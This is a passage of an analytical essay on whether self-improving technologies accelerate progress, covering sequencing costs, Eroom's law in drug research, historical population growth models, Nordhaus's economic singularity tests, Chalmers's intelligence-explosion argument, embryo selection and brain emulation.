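The first human genome made the largest contribution. Short reads are useful only because there is a reference to compare them with, so, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out, the expensive first genome made later ones cheap. But this was mostly a one-time gain. Further genomes refine the reference and give developers a standard for checking their machines, which improves accuracy more than it lowers cost.

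Enzymes are a better candidate for a continuing loop. Sequencers copy DNA with polymerases, enzymes that engineers have altered to accept the tagged letters. Cheap sequencing helps people find useful enzymes in nature and check altered versions, and Ultima Genomics (2026) lists enzyme discovery among the uses of its machines. However, the gene for an enzyme is short. At the NHGRI centres' costs in October 2007, reading a gene of 2,500 letters six times over came to about $6. Someone comparing 10,000 altered versions would have spent about $60,000 on sequencing then and almost nothing now, but they would still have to make the enzymes and test how well each one works in a sequencer.

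The cost record also suggests that the loop is weak. By October 2011, sequencing was about a thousand times cheaper than four years earlier. If sequences were an important input to research on sequencers, the cost should have kept falling at least as fast. Instead, it took four years to halve again. Illumina's market position may explain part of the slowdown, but a strong loop would probably have made the cost fall faster than it did.

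Sequencing does have the weaker loop that runs through the market. Cheaper sequencing led people to do far more of it, and the cumulative output of the NHGRI centres rose about 35,000-fold between October 2007 and May 2022. (Genetic enhancement of human intelligence could in principle create another loop, but each turn would take as long as a child needs to grow up and become a scientist.)

### New drugs per billion dollars

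A technology that does not improve itself could still speed up the work that uses it. Cheap sequencing is most likely to have done so in drug research, because companies need to know which genes and proteins are involved in a disease.

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. From 1950 the number halved about every nine years, and by 2010 it had fallen roughly a hundredfold. They called this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, sequencing, compound screening and computing became far cheaper. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, puts the cost of a new drug in 2010 at $2.17 billion, including failures. It jokingly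 extrapolates the trend to an "anti-singularity" in 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's entire economic output.

Drug discovery has a worse record than chips, where research productivity fell only when measured by percentage growth. In drugs, the number of new products per dollar fell. Approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per approval grew.

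Scannell and his co-authors gave four explanations. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to beat all the good old ones, which become cheap once their patents expire. Regulators also tighten their rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. Companies tended to overspend on research while profits were high. And the industry relied too much on brute force, testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins and expecting the ones that did best to work in people.

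Scannell's later *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* put more weight on the laboratory models of disease that researchers use to choose which compounds to try in patients. Good models, such as animals with bacterial infections, led to effective drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so there is little money in using the same models to find more. Research has moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the models are poor predictors of what will happen in patients.

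Cheap screening can't make up for poor models. Suppose a company tests 100 compounds and picks the highest scorer, and scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well the compounds work in people. If both follow a bell curve, testing 10,000 compounds instead raises the expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the average, by about 54 percent. But a drop in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.33 offsets the whole gain from screening a hundred times as many compounds.

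The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell accepts that research productivity has risen, though modestly compared with the earlier fall. Genetics seems to have helped, because it can identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and can be modelled well. Many of these diseases are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer potential patients. Counting approvals therefore overstates how much the recovery has benefited health, although any such count is crude because it gives a Covid vaccine the same weight as a minor cancer drug.

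More money did not accelerate drug discovery either. For decades, successful drugs paid for more and more research, but each dollar of it produced less. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, and research spending now exceeds profits.

### How long trials take

A company must test a drug in people before regulators will approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures from the FDA.

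| Phase | People | Duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mainly safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70 percent |
| 2, signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33 percent |
| 3, comparison with alternatives | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 percent |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that 6 or 7 percent of drugs tested in people get through. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, an October 2026 news report, gives an approval rate of around 12 percent, little changed in decades, and puts the industry's spending on human trials at about $140 billion a year.

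Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how little of this time faster design can save. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says that AI both identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the team went from choosing the target to nominating a candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. The Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, more than twice as long as the design work. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and measure how fast their lungs decline. Faster computing can't shorten those 52 weeks, so here too the step that machines can't speed up limits the whole process.

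### AI-designed drugs

People who expect biology to accelerate can reply that Eroom's law describes a period before biology became an information technology. Sequencing a genome still cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2010, and a drug can take a decade or more to go from idea to approval, so cheap sequencing could hardly have affected approvals before then. The better results since 2010 are consistent with this reply. On this view, companies will now use AI to find patterns in the new data and predict which drugs will fail before they pay for a trial.

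The timing argument holds for sequencing, but computers have assisted drug research for decades, and its productivity fell throughout. Scannell expected AI to help mostly with chemistry, which was already the easier part. For poorly understood diseases, he argued, the data are too unreliable to train on, and companies have little reason to pay for better disease models because competitors can use the results for free. He wrote before the most recent AI systems, and a more capable AI might do better with bad data or design better experiments, but the experiments would still have to be run.

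Even perfect predictions of which drugs will succeed would not undo Eroom's law. If about 12 percent of drugs that enter trials win approval, a company that tested only those drugs would need roughly one-eighth as many trials for each success. It would save a smaller share of its money, since many failures end early and cheaply. Productivity had fallen a hundredfold by 2010, so most of the loss would remain. An eightfold gain would still help patients greatly, and some companies are working towards it by simulating trials. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials in advance and has been right about five of the six, according to KSL, a record that coin tosses would match or beat about 11 percent of the time.

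As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with conventional physics-based simulations. At least two earlier AI candidates have failed, one in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2. Another candidate, rentosertib, improved lung function in a Phase 2 trial, more so at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients.

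Trial results for AI-discovered drugs are so far encouraging on safety, the focus of Phase 1, but unclear on effectiveness, which Phase 2 begins to test. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of these drugs passed Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only about 40 percent passed Phase 2, which was no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase 2 success rate of 45 percent, against 29 percent across the industry. Both sources rely on limited data, and the apparent advantage in Phase 2 depends heavily on which industry average one uses.

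If the better figures hold up, 85 percent of drugs would pass Phase 1 instead of 70 percent, and 45 percent would pass Phase 2 instead of 29 percent. If the Phase 3 rate stayed the same, about 1.9 times as many of the drugs that enter trials would succeed. This would offset roughly eight years of the old decline. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. At the same event, the chemist Michael Levitt said that good computer models exist for atoms and proteins but not for patients.

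Rapid improvement, self-improvement and wider acceleration are thus separate, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Sequencing improved about a thousandfold in four years with little help from its own output, and drug research has so far gained only modestly from it. A steep fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, or of anything else, doesn't show what caused the fall or whether the cost had been the main limit on progress.

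## Human population and the world economy

For much of history, human population grew faster than exponentially. This growth is the best evidence that a feedback loop can run away without computers or AI. The loop broke in the twentieth century, and how it broke bears on whether computers could restart it.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 2026

In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve:

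N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The engineers gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since their fit was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. But the curve was typically within about 7 percent of the population estimates.

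The growth exponent r is about 2 here, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining until 2026. The engineers attributed this to people's ability to communicate. In most species, more individuals means more competition for food, but people can join forces against nature, and a larger alliance may do better than a small one.

| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population |
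|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion |

For decades the real population was larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday in 2026. According to United Nations estimates, the curve overtook the population around 1995.

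The loop had weakened well before that. By the late 1970s population was growing more slowly than the curve predicted, but it was still above the curve and took almost twenty years to fall back to it. The fit also did not determine the doomsday date very well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, points out that a curve with a doomsday around 2100 and a slightly different exponent fits reasonably well too.

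### More people, more ideas

The engineers had no economic theory of why larger populations should grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one.

His model starts with food. Output depends on technology A and the number of people p, who share a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α is below 1, because twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Income per person, Y/p, therefore falls as the population rises.

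The economist Thomas Malthus argued that when income is above a certain level, more children survive and the population grows, which pushes income back down. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person. If α is two-thirds, doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people.

The last step concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Inventing a better plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so more inventors means faster progress for everyone the invention reaches. If g is the research productivity of one person,

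dA/dt = g p A

Technology's percentage growth rate is then gp, and the population's is 1/(1−α) times as high. Combining the steps gives

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

This is von Foerster's curve, with an exponent of exactly 2.

The population loop can run away even if ideas become considerably harder to find. With AI researchers, growth runs away only if λ exceeds β. In Kremer's model, doubling technology multiplies the number of potential inventors by eight instead of two, so growth runs away if 3λ exceeds β. But with Jones's estimate for the modern US economy, a β of about 3 when λ is 1, the loop would be right at the threshold and population would have grown only exponentially. Kremer combines the historical record with modern growth rates and gets values equivalent to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. Ideas may have become harder to find recently, or land may matter less than he assumes. He says that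 land's share of output could be as low as a tenth once the model includes capital, in which case it would be enough for 10λ to exceed β.

### The historical evidence

Kremer's data begin a million years ago, when there were perhaps 125,000 people and the population grew by 0.0003 percent a year. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, and growth was 0.06 percent. By 1800 the population was 900 million and growth was 0.6 percent, and in the 1960s there were about 3 billion people and growth was about 2 percent.

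He compared population growth rates with population size across 37 periods and found that growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. If growth had followed this line from 1960, the population would have become infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

The statistical fit is weaker than it looks. Every growth rate before 1700 was below 0.3 percent, so those periods cluster in one corner of the graph and the last three centuries largely determine the slope. When Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced periods, the slope doubled.

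He also considered a model in which technology speeds up by itself, regardless of the number of people. This model can reproduce the ancient population record just as well. But it implies that technical progress should have become eight times as fast when technology doubled after the Second World War, and nothing like that happened. This counts against the idea that existing knowledge speeds up the creation of new knowledge enough to cause runaway growth without more people working on it.

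His other evidence comes from a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. A larger region could hold more people, so it should have invented more. By 1500 the Old World had about five people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had fewer than 0.4, though they had cities and farming. Australia had fewer than 0.03, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians had simpler tools than the mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

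The order matches Kremer's prediction, and here population cannot simply be a proxy for the passage of time. However, five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals and many of the best cereals that people could domesticate, which would have helped it even if its population had been small.

The oldest population figures are weak. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) objected that Kremer's three estimates from before 10,000 BC come from a forty-year-old article that cited no sources and appeared in a journal without peer review. Figures for the next ten thousand years rest on archaeology until about 200 BC, when Roman and Chinese censuses begin to help. Kremer had already answered part of this objection by arguing that random errors would hide the relationship rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the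 growth that follows look too fast. He also gets nearly the same slope using only the data after 200 BC. Without the Stone Age figures, there is therefore still a case for a loop, but not for the claim that it ran for a million years.

### Why richer people broke the loop

In the simple model population adjusts instantly to the food supply. Kremer then drops this assumption, and the loop undermines itself.

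Technology improves faster as the population grows, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Eventually food and other goods increase faster than the number of people, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, this makes the population grow even faster because fewer children die, but at high incomes people choose to have fewer children. Kremer cites several explanations, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on childcare, and that they spend more on each child's education. Once most people have high incomes, population growth falls.

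World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent. On Kremer's fitted line, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking service, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling birth rates. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two.

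Von Foerster and his colleagues expected that if people did not limit births, their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" by crowding rather than starve. But birth rates fell without the worldwide system of population control that the engineers had wanted.

Population would soon have fallen behind the curve anyway. If every woman had eight surviving children and a generation took 25 years, population would grow by about 5.5 percent a year, and from about 2009 the curve required faster growth than that. Ord's point about generation times applies here, because people take decades to grow up.

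There are more potential inventors today than ever, but with lower birth rates, new ideas no longer lead to proportionally more people who can look for the next ones. Sandberg describes a proposal by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that better education might make up for the smaller number of people, because parents with fewer children invest more in each. This has happened to some extent, as a growing share of the population now does research. But that share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the number of years a person can spend in school is also limited.

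### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Forecasts of economic growth vary widely depending on how the historical record is extended. In 2020 David Roodman, then an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. His model included random shocks, so a temporary slowdown in growth would not disprove it. The model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but the model suggests that long-run growth is unstable and that the slower growth of recent decades may be a temporary departure from the trend.

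Hanson instead sees a few long periods of exponential growth, in which the growth rate changes little, with abrupt transitions between them. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, a blog post on his work, says that growth became about 250 times as fast with farming, then 60 times as fast again with industry. If the world economy now doubles every 15 years, it doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 225,000 years before that.

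Kremer's own table fits Hanson's account better over much of recorded history. Population rose from 7 million in 4000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, growing about 0.08 percent a year. From the year 1 to 1500, growth averaged only 0.06 percent a year, although a growth rate proportional to population would have risen about 24-fold between 4000 BC and the year 1. Both observed rates are close to a doubling every 900 years. After about 1650 the record looks more like Roodman's curve, since the growth rate climbed from 0.2 percent to 2 percent over three centuries. But a gradual version of Hanson's second transition would look much the same.

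Hanson's pattern suggests that another transition could come this century, because industry has lasted for about as many doublings as farming did. If growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250, as in earlier transitions, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Foresight quotes Hanson as saying every week to every month.) Foresight finds this hard to believe and notes that the factor fell from 250 to 60. If it falls by the same proportion again, to 15, the economy would double every year.

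All of this extrapolates from two transitions without identifying a cause for a third. Roodman's curve, by contrast, treats output as one quantity and leaves out the cause of past acceleration. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argues that population growth may have driven the acceleration and "just won't really happen going forward". The commenter adds that slow growth tends to persist, and that accounting for this in Roodman's model would delay its explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. If population was the cause, the curve describes a feedback loop that no longer exists, and forecasting another explosion requires a new source of researchers or a substitute for them.

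### Whether information can replace everything else

Computing is an obvious candidate for a substitute. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021), a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, asked whether computing could make the whole economy accelerate. The details below are from a late draft (Nordhaus, 2017).

Cheap computing does not necessarily speed up economic growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, which Nordhaus calls "stuff". As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between information and these other inputs. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs eventually limit growth. If it is above 1, businesses keep replacing them with cheap information, and growth speeds up.

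In his example, the workforce stays constant, computers and software become 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades but "goes off the charts after about 70 years". By then, nearly all production is of information equipment, which helps to produce more of the same. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages soar because output grows faster than that share falls.

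In the equations behind this example, output grows as a double exponential, so it never becomes infinite. Nordhaus defines his economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. He assumes that computers improve steadily and does not require them to do any research, so the acceleration comes from substitution alone. This version of the broad claim could be true even if AI never improved itself.

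### How the tests came out

Nordhaus first looked at demand. If people spent a growing share of their income on the fastest-improving products, overall growth would rise towards the growth rate of those products. Across 89 categories of US consumption between 1929 and 2012, the categories whose prices fell fastest instead lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products gained share as they got cheaper, but closer analysis did not consistently show that the lower prices were the reason. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2015) had thought that demand could produce a singularity, but by 2017 he had concluded that it could raise growth only to the growth rate of the fastest-improving products.

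He applied six tests to supply.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding in US data to about 2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s and slowed after 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
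| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio slowly falling or flat | Negative |
| Information equipment and software make up more of all capital | Share rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers | No broad increase | Negative |

Nordhaus included the last test because official statistics may miss improvements in digital products. If better computers were transforming the economy unnoticed, the industries that buy them should have become more productive.

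Two tests were positive, three negative and one ambiguous. Even the positive ones pointed to a distant date. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, and at the recent pace capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to lead to a singularity. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". The published version uses a somewhat different set of tests, including wage growth. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion counts two positive results out of seven.

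### What has changed since Nordhaus's data

Capital's share has continued to rise by his measure, which counts all income that does not go to workers. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reports that in 2022 labour's share of US income was at its lowest since the Great Depression. But the share that workers lost did not necessarily pay for machines. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimated the cost of capital and found that pure profits, not capital costs, had risen to offset the fall in labour's share. A company with little competition can collect such profits without replacing workers with machines, so this positive result was probably weaker than it looked.

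The share of information capital is the test whose result is most likely to have changed. Nordhaus found that computers and related equipment were falling as a share of all capital, even as software and other intellectual property rose. Companies have since spent heavily on data centres for AI, which should have slowed or reversed the fall in equipment's share. Information capital's total share still moves slowly, because buildings and other long-lived assets are worth tens of trillions of dollars, while chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

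Productivity has grown somewhat faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, but it grew at similar rates in earlier booms. There is no clear reason to reverse any of the three negative results.

A more serious limitation is that the tests could miss a singularity that begins in AI research. They can detect one in which computers gradually take over the ordinary economy, and Nordhaus notes that his mechanism differs from models in which growth comes from the production of knowledge. If AI began to replace AI researchers, the effect would start in a tiny industry. As in Moravec's model of chips, it could stay too small to notice in economic data until the last few years before the singularity. The negative results are good evidence that computing had not started runaway growth across the economy by 2014, but weak evidence about what AI could do later.

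The elasticity can also change. Nordhaus estimated it for machines that mostly helped people to work. He argues that AI would be different, and gives the example of an aircraft that needs fewer pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output of each pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. A past elasticity near 1 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of machines that can do the whole job.

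### Information without more minds

Better crops were enough for Kremer's loop, because they fed more people and some of those people had ideas. The loop did not need AI, or even information technology in the strict sense. A technology closes this kind of loop if it increases the number of minds that can improve it.

Communication still mattered, because an idea helps only the people it reaches. Isolated Tasmania, for example, could not benefit from inventions made in China. Writing, printing, the telegraph and later the internet let more inventors build on each other's work. This supports the broad claim and resembles von Foerster's explanation. But the gain from connecting separate groups of inventors ends once everyone is connected. After that, better communication can still make researchers more productive, though their number depends on births and education.

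The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus. In the middle of that period, population growth peaked and US productivity growth slowed. If better information handling were enough to sustain the old feedback loop between population and technology, growth should have kept accelerating in those decades. Computers made researchers more effective, but they did not replace the additional researchers that faster population growth would have produced.

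Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if "mental capital becomes copyable", whether through AI or through simulations of human brains. The important difference from Kremer's loop is that raising and training a human researcher takes about 25 years, while copying a program takes minutes if a computer is free to run it.

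## Enhanced and emulated human minds

Human researchers limit the pace of progress. A genetic technique or an implant that made them much cleverer would loosen that limit, and so would a computer that ran copies of their minds. The claim that mentions only AI may therefore be too narrow.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of which improve people. Computers might become intelligent in their own right, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might also work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge called merging people with computers and networks "intelligence amplification", and thought it was probably much easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

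One of his suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams outplayed computers because people could contribute something the programs lacked, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Yudkowsky used enhanced people to illustrate the intelligence explosion itself. He reasoned that if brain-computer interfaces made their users more intelligent, those users would probably design the next generation of interfaces.

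### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

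1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

He concludes that there will be AI++, barring "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. By "soon" he means within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. One objection is that the brain depends on processes that nobody can reproduce artificially. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

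The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Sexual reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level mind, does not qualify because, as Chalmers points out, people don't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex.

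The third premise is Good's argument again. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for AI++.

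Chalmers regards this thesis as the most promising target for critics. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. Intelligence might also have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

The thesis also doesn't by itself imply faster-than-exponential growth. If each generation takes equally long and increases intelligence by the same percentage, growth is only exponential. Chalmers expects generations to get shorter because the systems will run on faster hardware, which is a separate assumption.

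He also shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence. It applies to any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability, as may be true of programming. Other abilities increase only if they correlate with the self-amplifying one. This is a useful test for technologies that help people think, because most of them improve some abilities much more than others.

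### Engelbart's tools for thinking

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, planned such a loop three decades before Vinge's essay. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to help people solve problems. Slides by Nielsen (2015) quote his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Engelbart treated people and their language, methods, tools and training as one system, explicitly rejecting a collection of clever tricks. A new tool might therefore be of little use until people had learned a new way of working.

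Engelbart planned for his research group to build tools for writing, programming and organising their ideas, use them every day, and then build better ones with them. He called this bootstrapping.

The group was very productive. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated its system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with on-screen text editing, links between documents and a video conference. But this work did not lead to runaway progress. The group lost funding and staff during the 1970s, and other organisations, notably Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, turned similar ideas into the personal computer.

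In 2008 Hanson raised Engelbart's case in an online debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson had imagined a company whose tools improved each other so quickly that it could "basically 'take over the world'", and Engelbart's project was the closest real attempt he knew of. Engelbart never claimed that his group would get so far ahead, but he saw early that computer tools could improve each other, and he had a skilled team working on them for years. Hanson asked what odds of a takeoff would have been reasonable at the time.

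Yudkowsky answered that the tools had left the thinking brain unchanged. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer's brain still has to come up with them, using processes that nobody can observe by introspection. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive. He was also designing for users like himself, and no software could give an average user his abilities.

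Hanson found it hard to believe that computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive since 1950, especially at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even 50 percent would not be impressive unless it led to further gains. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. Compiling its own source code may make it run 50 percent faster, but it still produces the same code as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing.

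A small group also gets most of its technology from outside. Engelbart's group, for example, could improve its own editor but not the computers it bought. If a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it depends on, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up the total progress by 0.5 percent.

The group's decline is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation, because lack of money or poor management can also end a good project. The later history of computing is better evidence. Millions of programmers have used descendants of Engelbart's tools for decades, so the loop is no longer confined to one laboratory. The tools surely helped, yet the chip industry needed ever more researchers just to maintain steady percentage growth.

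### Embryo selection

Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests a few cells from each embryo, and implants the one with the best polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Ishii (2026) notes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that parents can already buy tests meant to identify "intelligent" embryos, although substantial clinical uncertainty remains.

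In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ if the predictions of IQ were as accurate as possible. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would then raise a child's expected IQ by 11.5 points.

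Actual predictions are much less accurate. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* combined the best available genetic scores for intelligence and education into one that explained 12 percent of the differences in general cognitive ability among 25-year-olds. The last two columns of the table estimate what a score this accurate would achieve.

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate | With a score that explains 12 percent | If its effect is half as large among siblings |
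|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 IQ points | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The last column roughly adjusts for the fact that embryos from the same couple are siblings. A score partly reflects the effect of growing up with educated parents, which siblings share, so the column halves the predicted gain. The forum post *How to Make Superbabies* gives figures close to those in the middle column, about 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for a hundred.

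Losses during fertility treatment reduce the gain further. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and a typical treatment produces only about five embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. Including such losses reduced his estimate to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

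A small gain in average IQ can still matter for research, because it greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 2.8 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, almost twice as many people would score above 145. With a gain of 11.5 points, more than nine times as many would. But these figures assume that all parents use the procedure, and the extra scientists would not start work for about 25 years.

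Repeated selection could produce much larger gains. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, select again, and repeat the process before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five generations and up to 130 after ten. The larger figure is hard to interpret because IQ scores compare people with each other, and no one has ever been nearly nine standard deviations above the average. The main technical obstacle, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is deriving eggs and sperm from stem cells. Branwen thought the technique was more than ten years away and might never reach the clinic.

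Iterated selection fits many generations of breeding into one human generation, but it does not shorten the feedback loop, because the child still has to grow up and train before helping to improve the technique. Selection also makes reproduction extendible only up to a point, because it cannot go beyond the variants the original donors carried. Further progress would require new genetic variants and a better understanding of what they do.

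### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant could enhance a researcher who is already trained, so a new version might arrive in years instead of decades. Today's implants mostly restore lost abilities. In two trials published in 2023, computers decoded the attempted speech of paralysed women at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. That is a large improvement for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy researcher can already talk faster.

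Even a much faster brain implant might not help. Bostrom has argued that healthy people have little to gain from one, since their eyes already deliver information far faster than they can think about it. To make someone more intelligent, an implant would have to take over some of the thinking, and nobody knows how to build one that does. If someone did build one, the slower biological part of the mind would become the bottleneck. For this reason Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

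*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways to remove that core. Surgeons might gradually replace the brain with artificial parts, or researchers might scan it, load the result into a computer, and enhance it there.

### Copying a brain

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Its makers would need to copy every relevant part accurately and know how each kind of part behaves, but they would not need to understand intelligence.

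Emulation by itself is not an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. Once a simulation thinks as the original person did, making it more accurate does not make it cleverer. He expects emulations to help by running on faster hardware, working in large groups, or revealing how the brain works so that someone can improve it.

An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone was very interesting. He asked whether running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years of its life would add up to any human insight. Emulated people have better prospects than the dog, since a thousand years of human thought has produced a great deal of science, but they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

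Copying may matter more than speed. A laboratory could train one emulated scientist for twenty years and then copy the trained scientist onto as many computers as it could afford.

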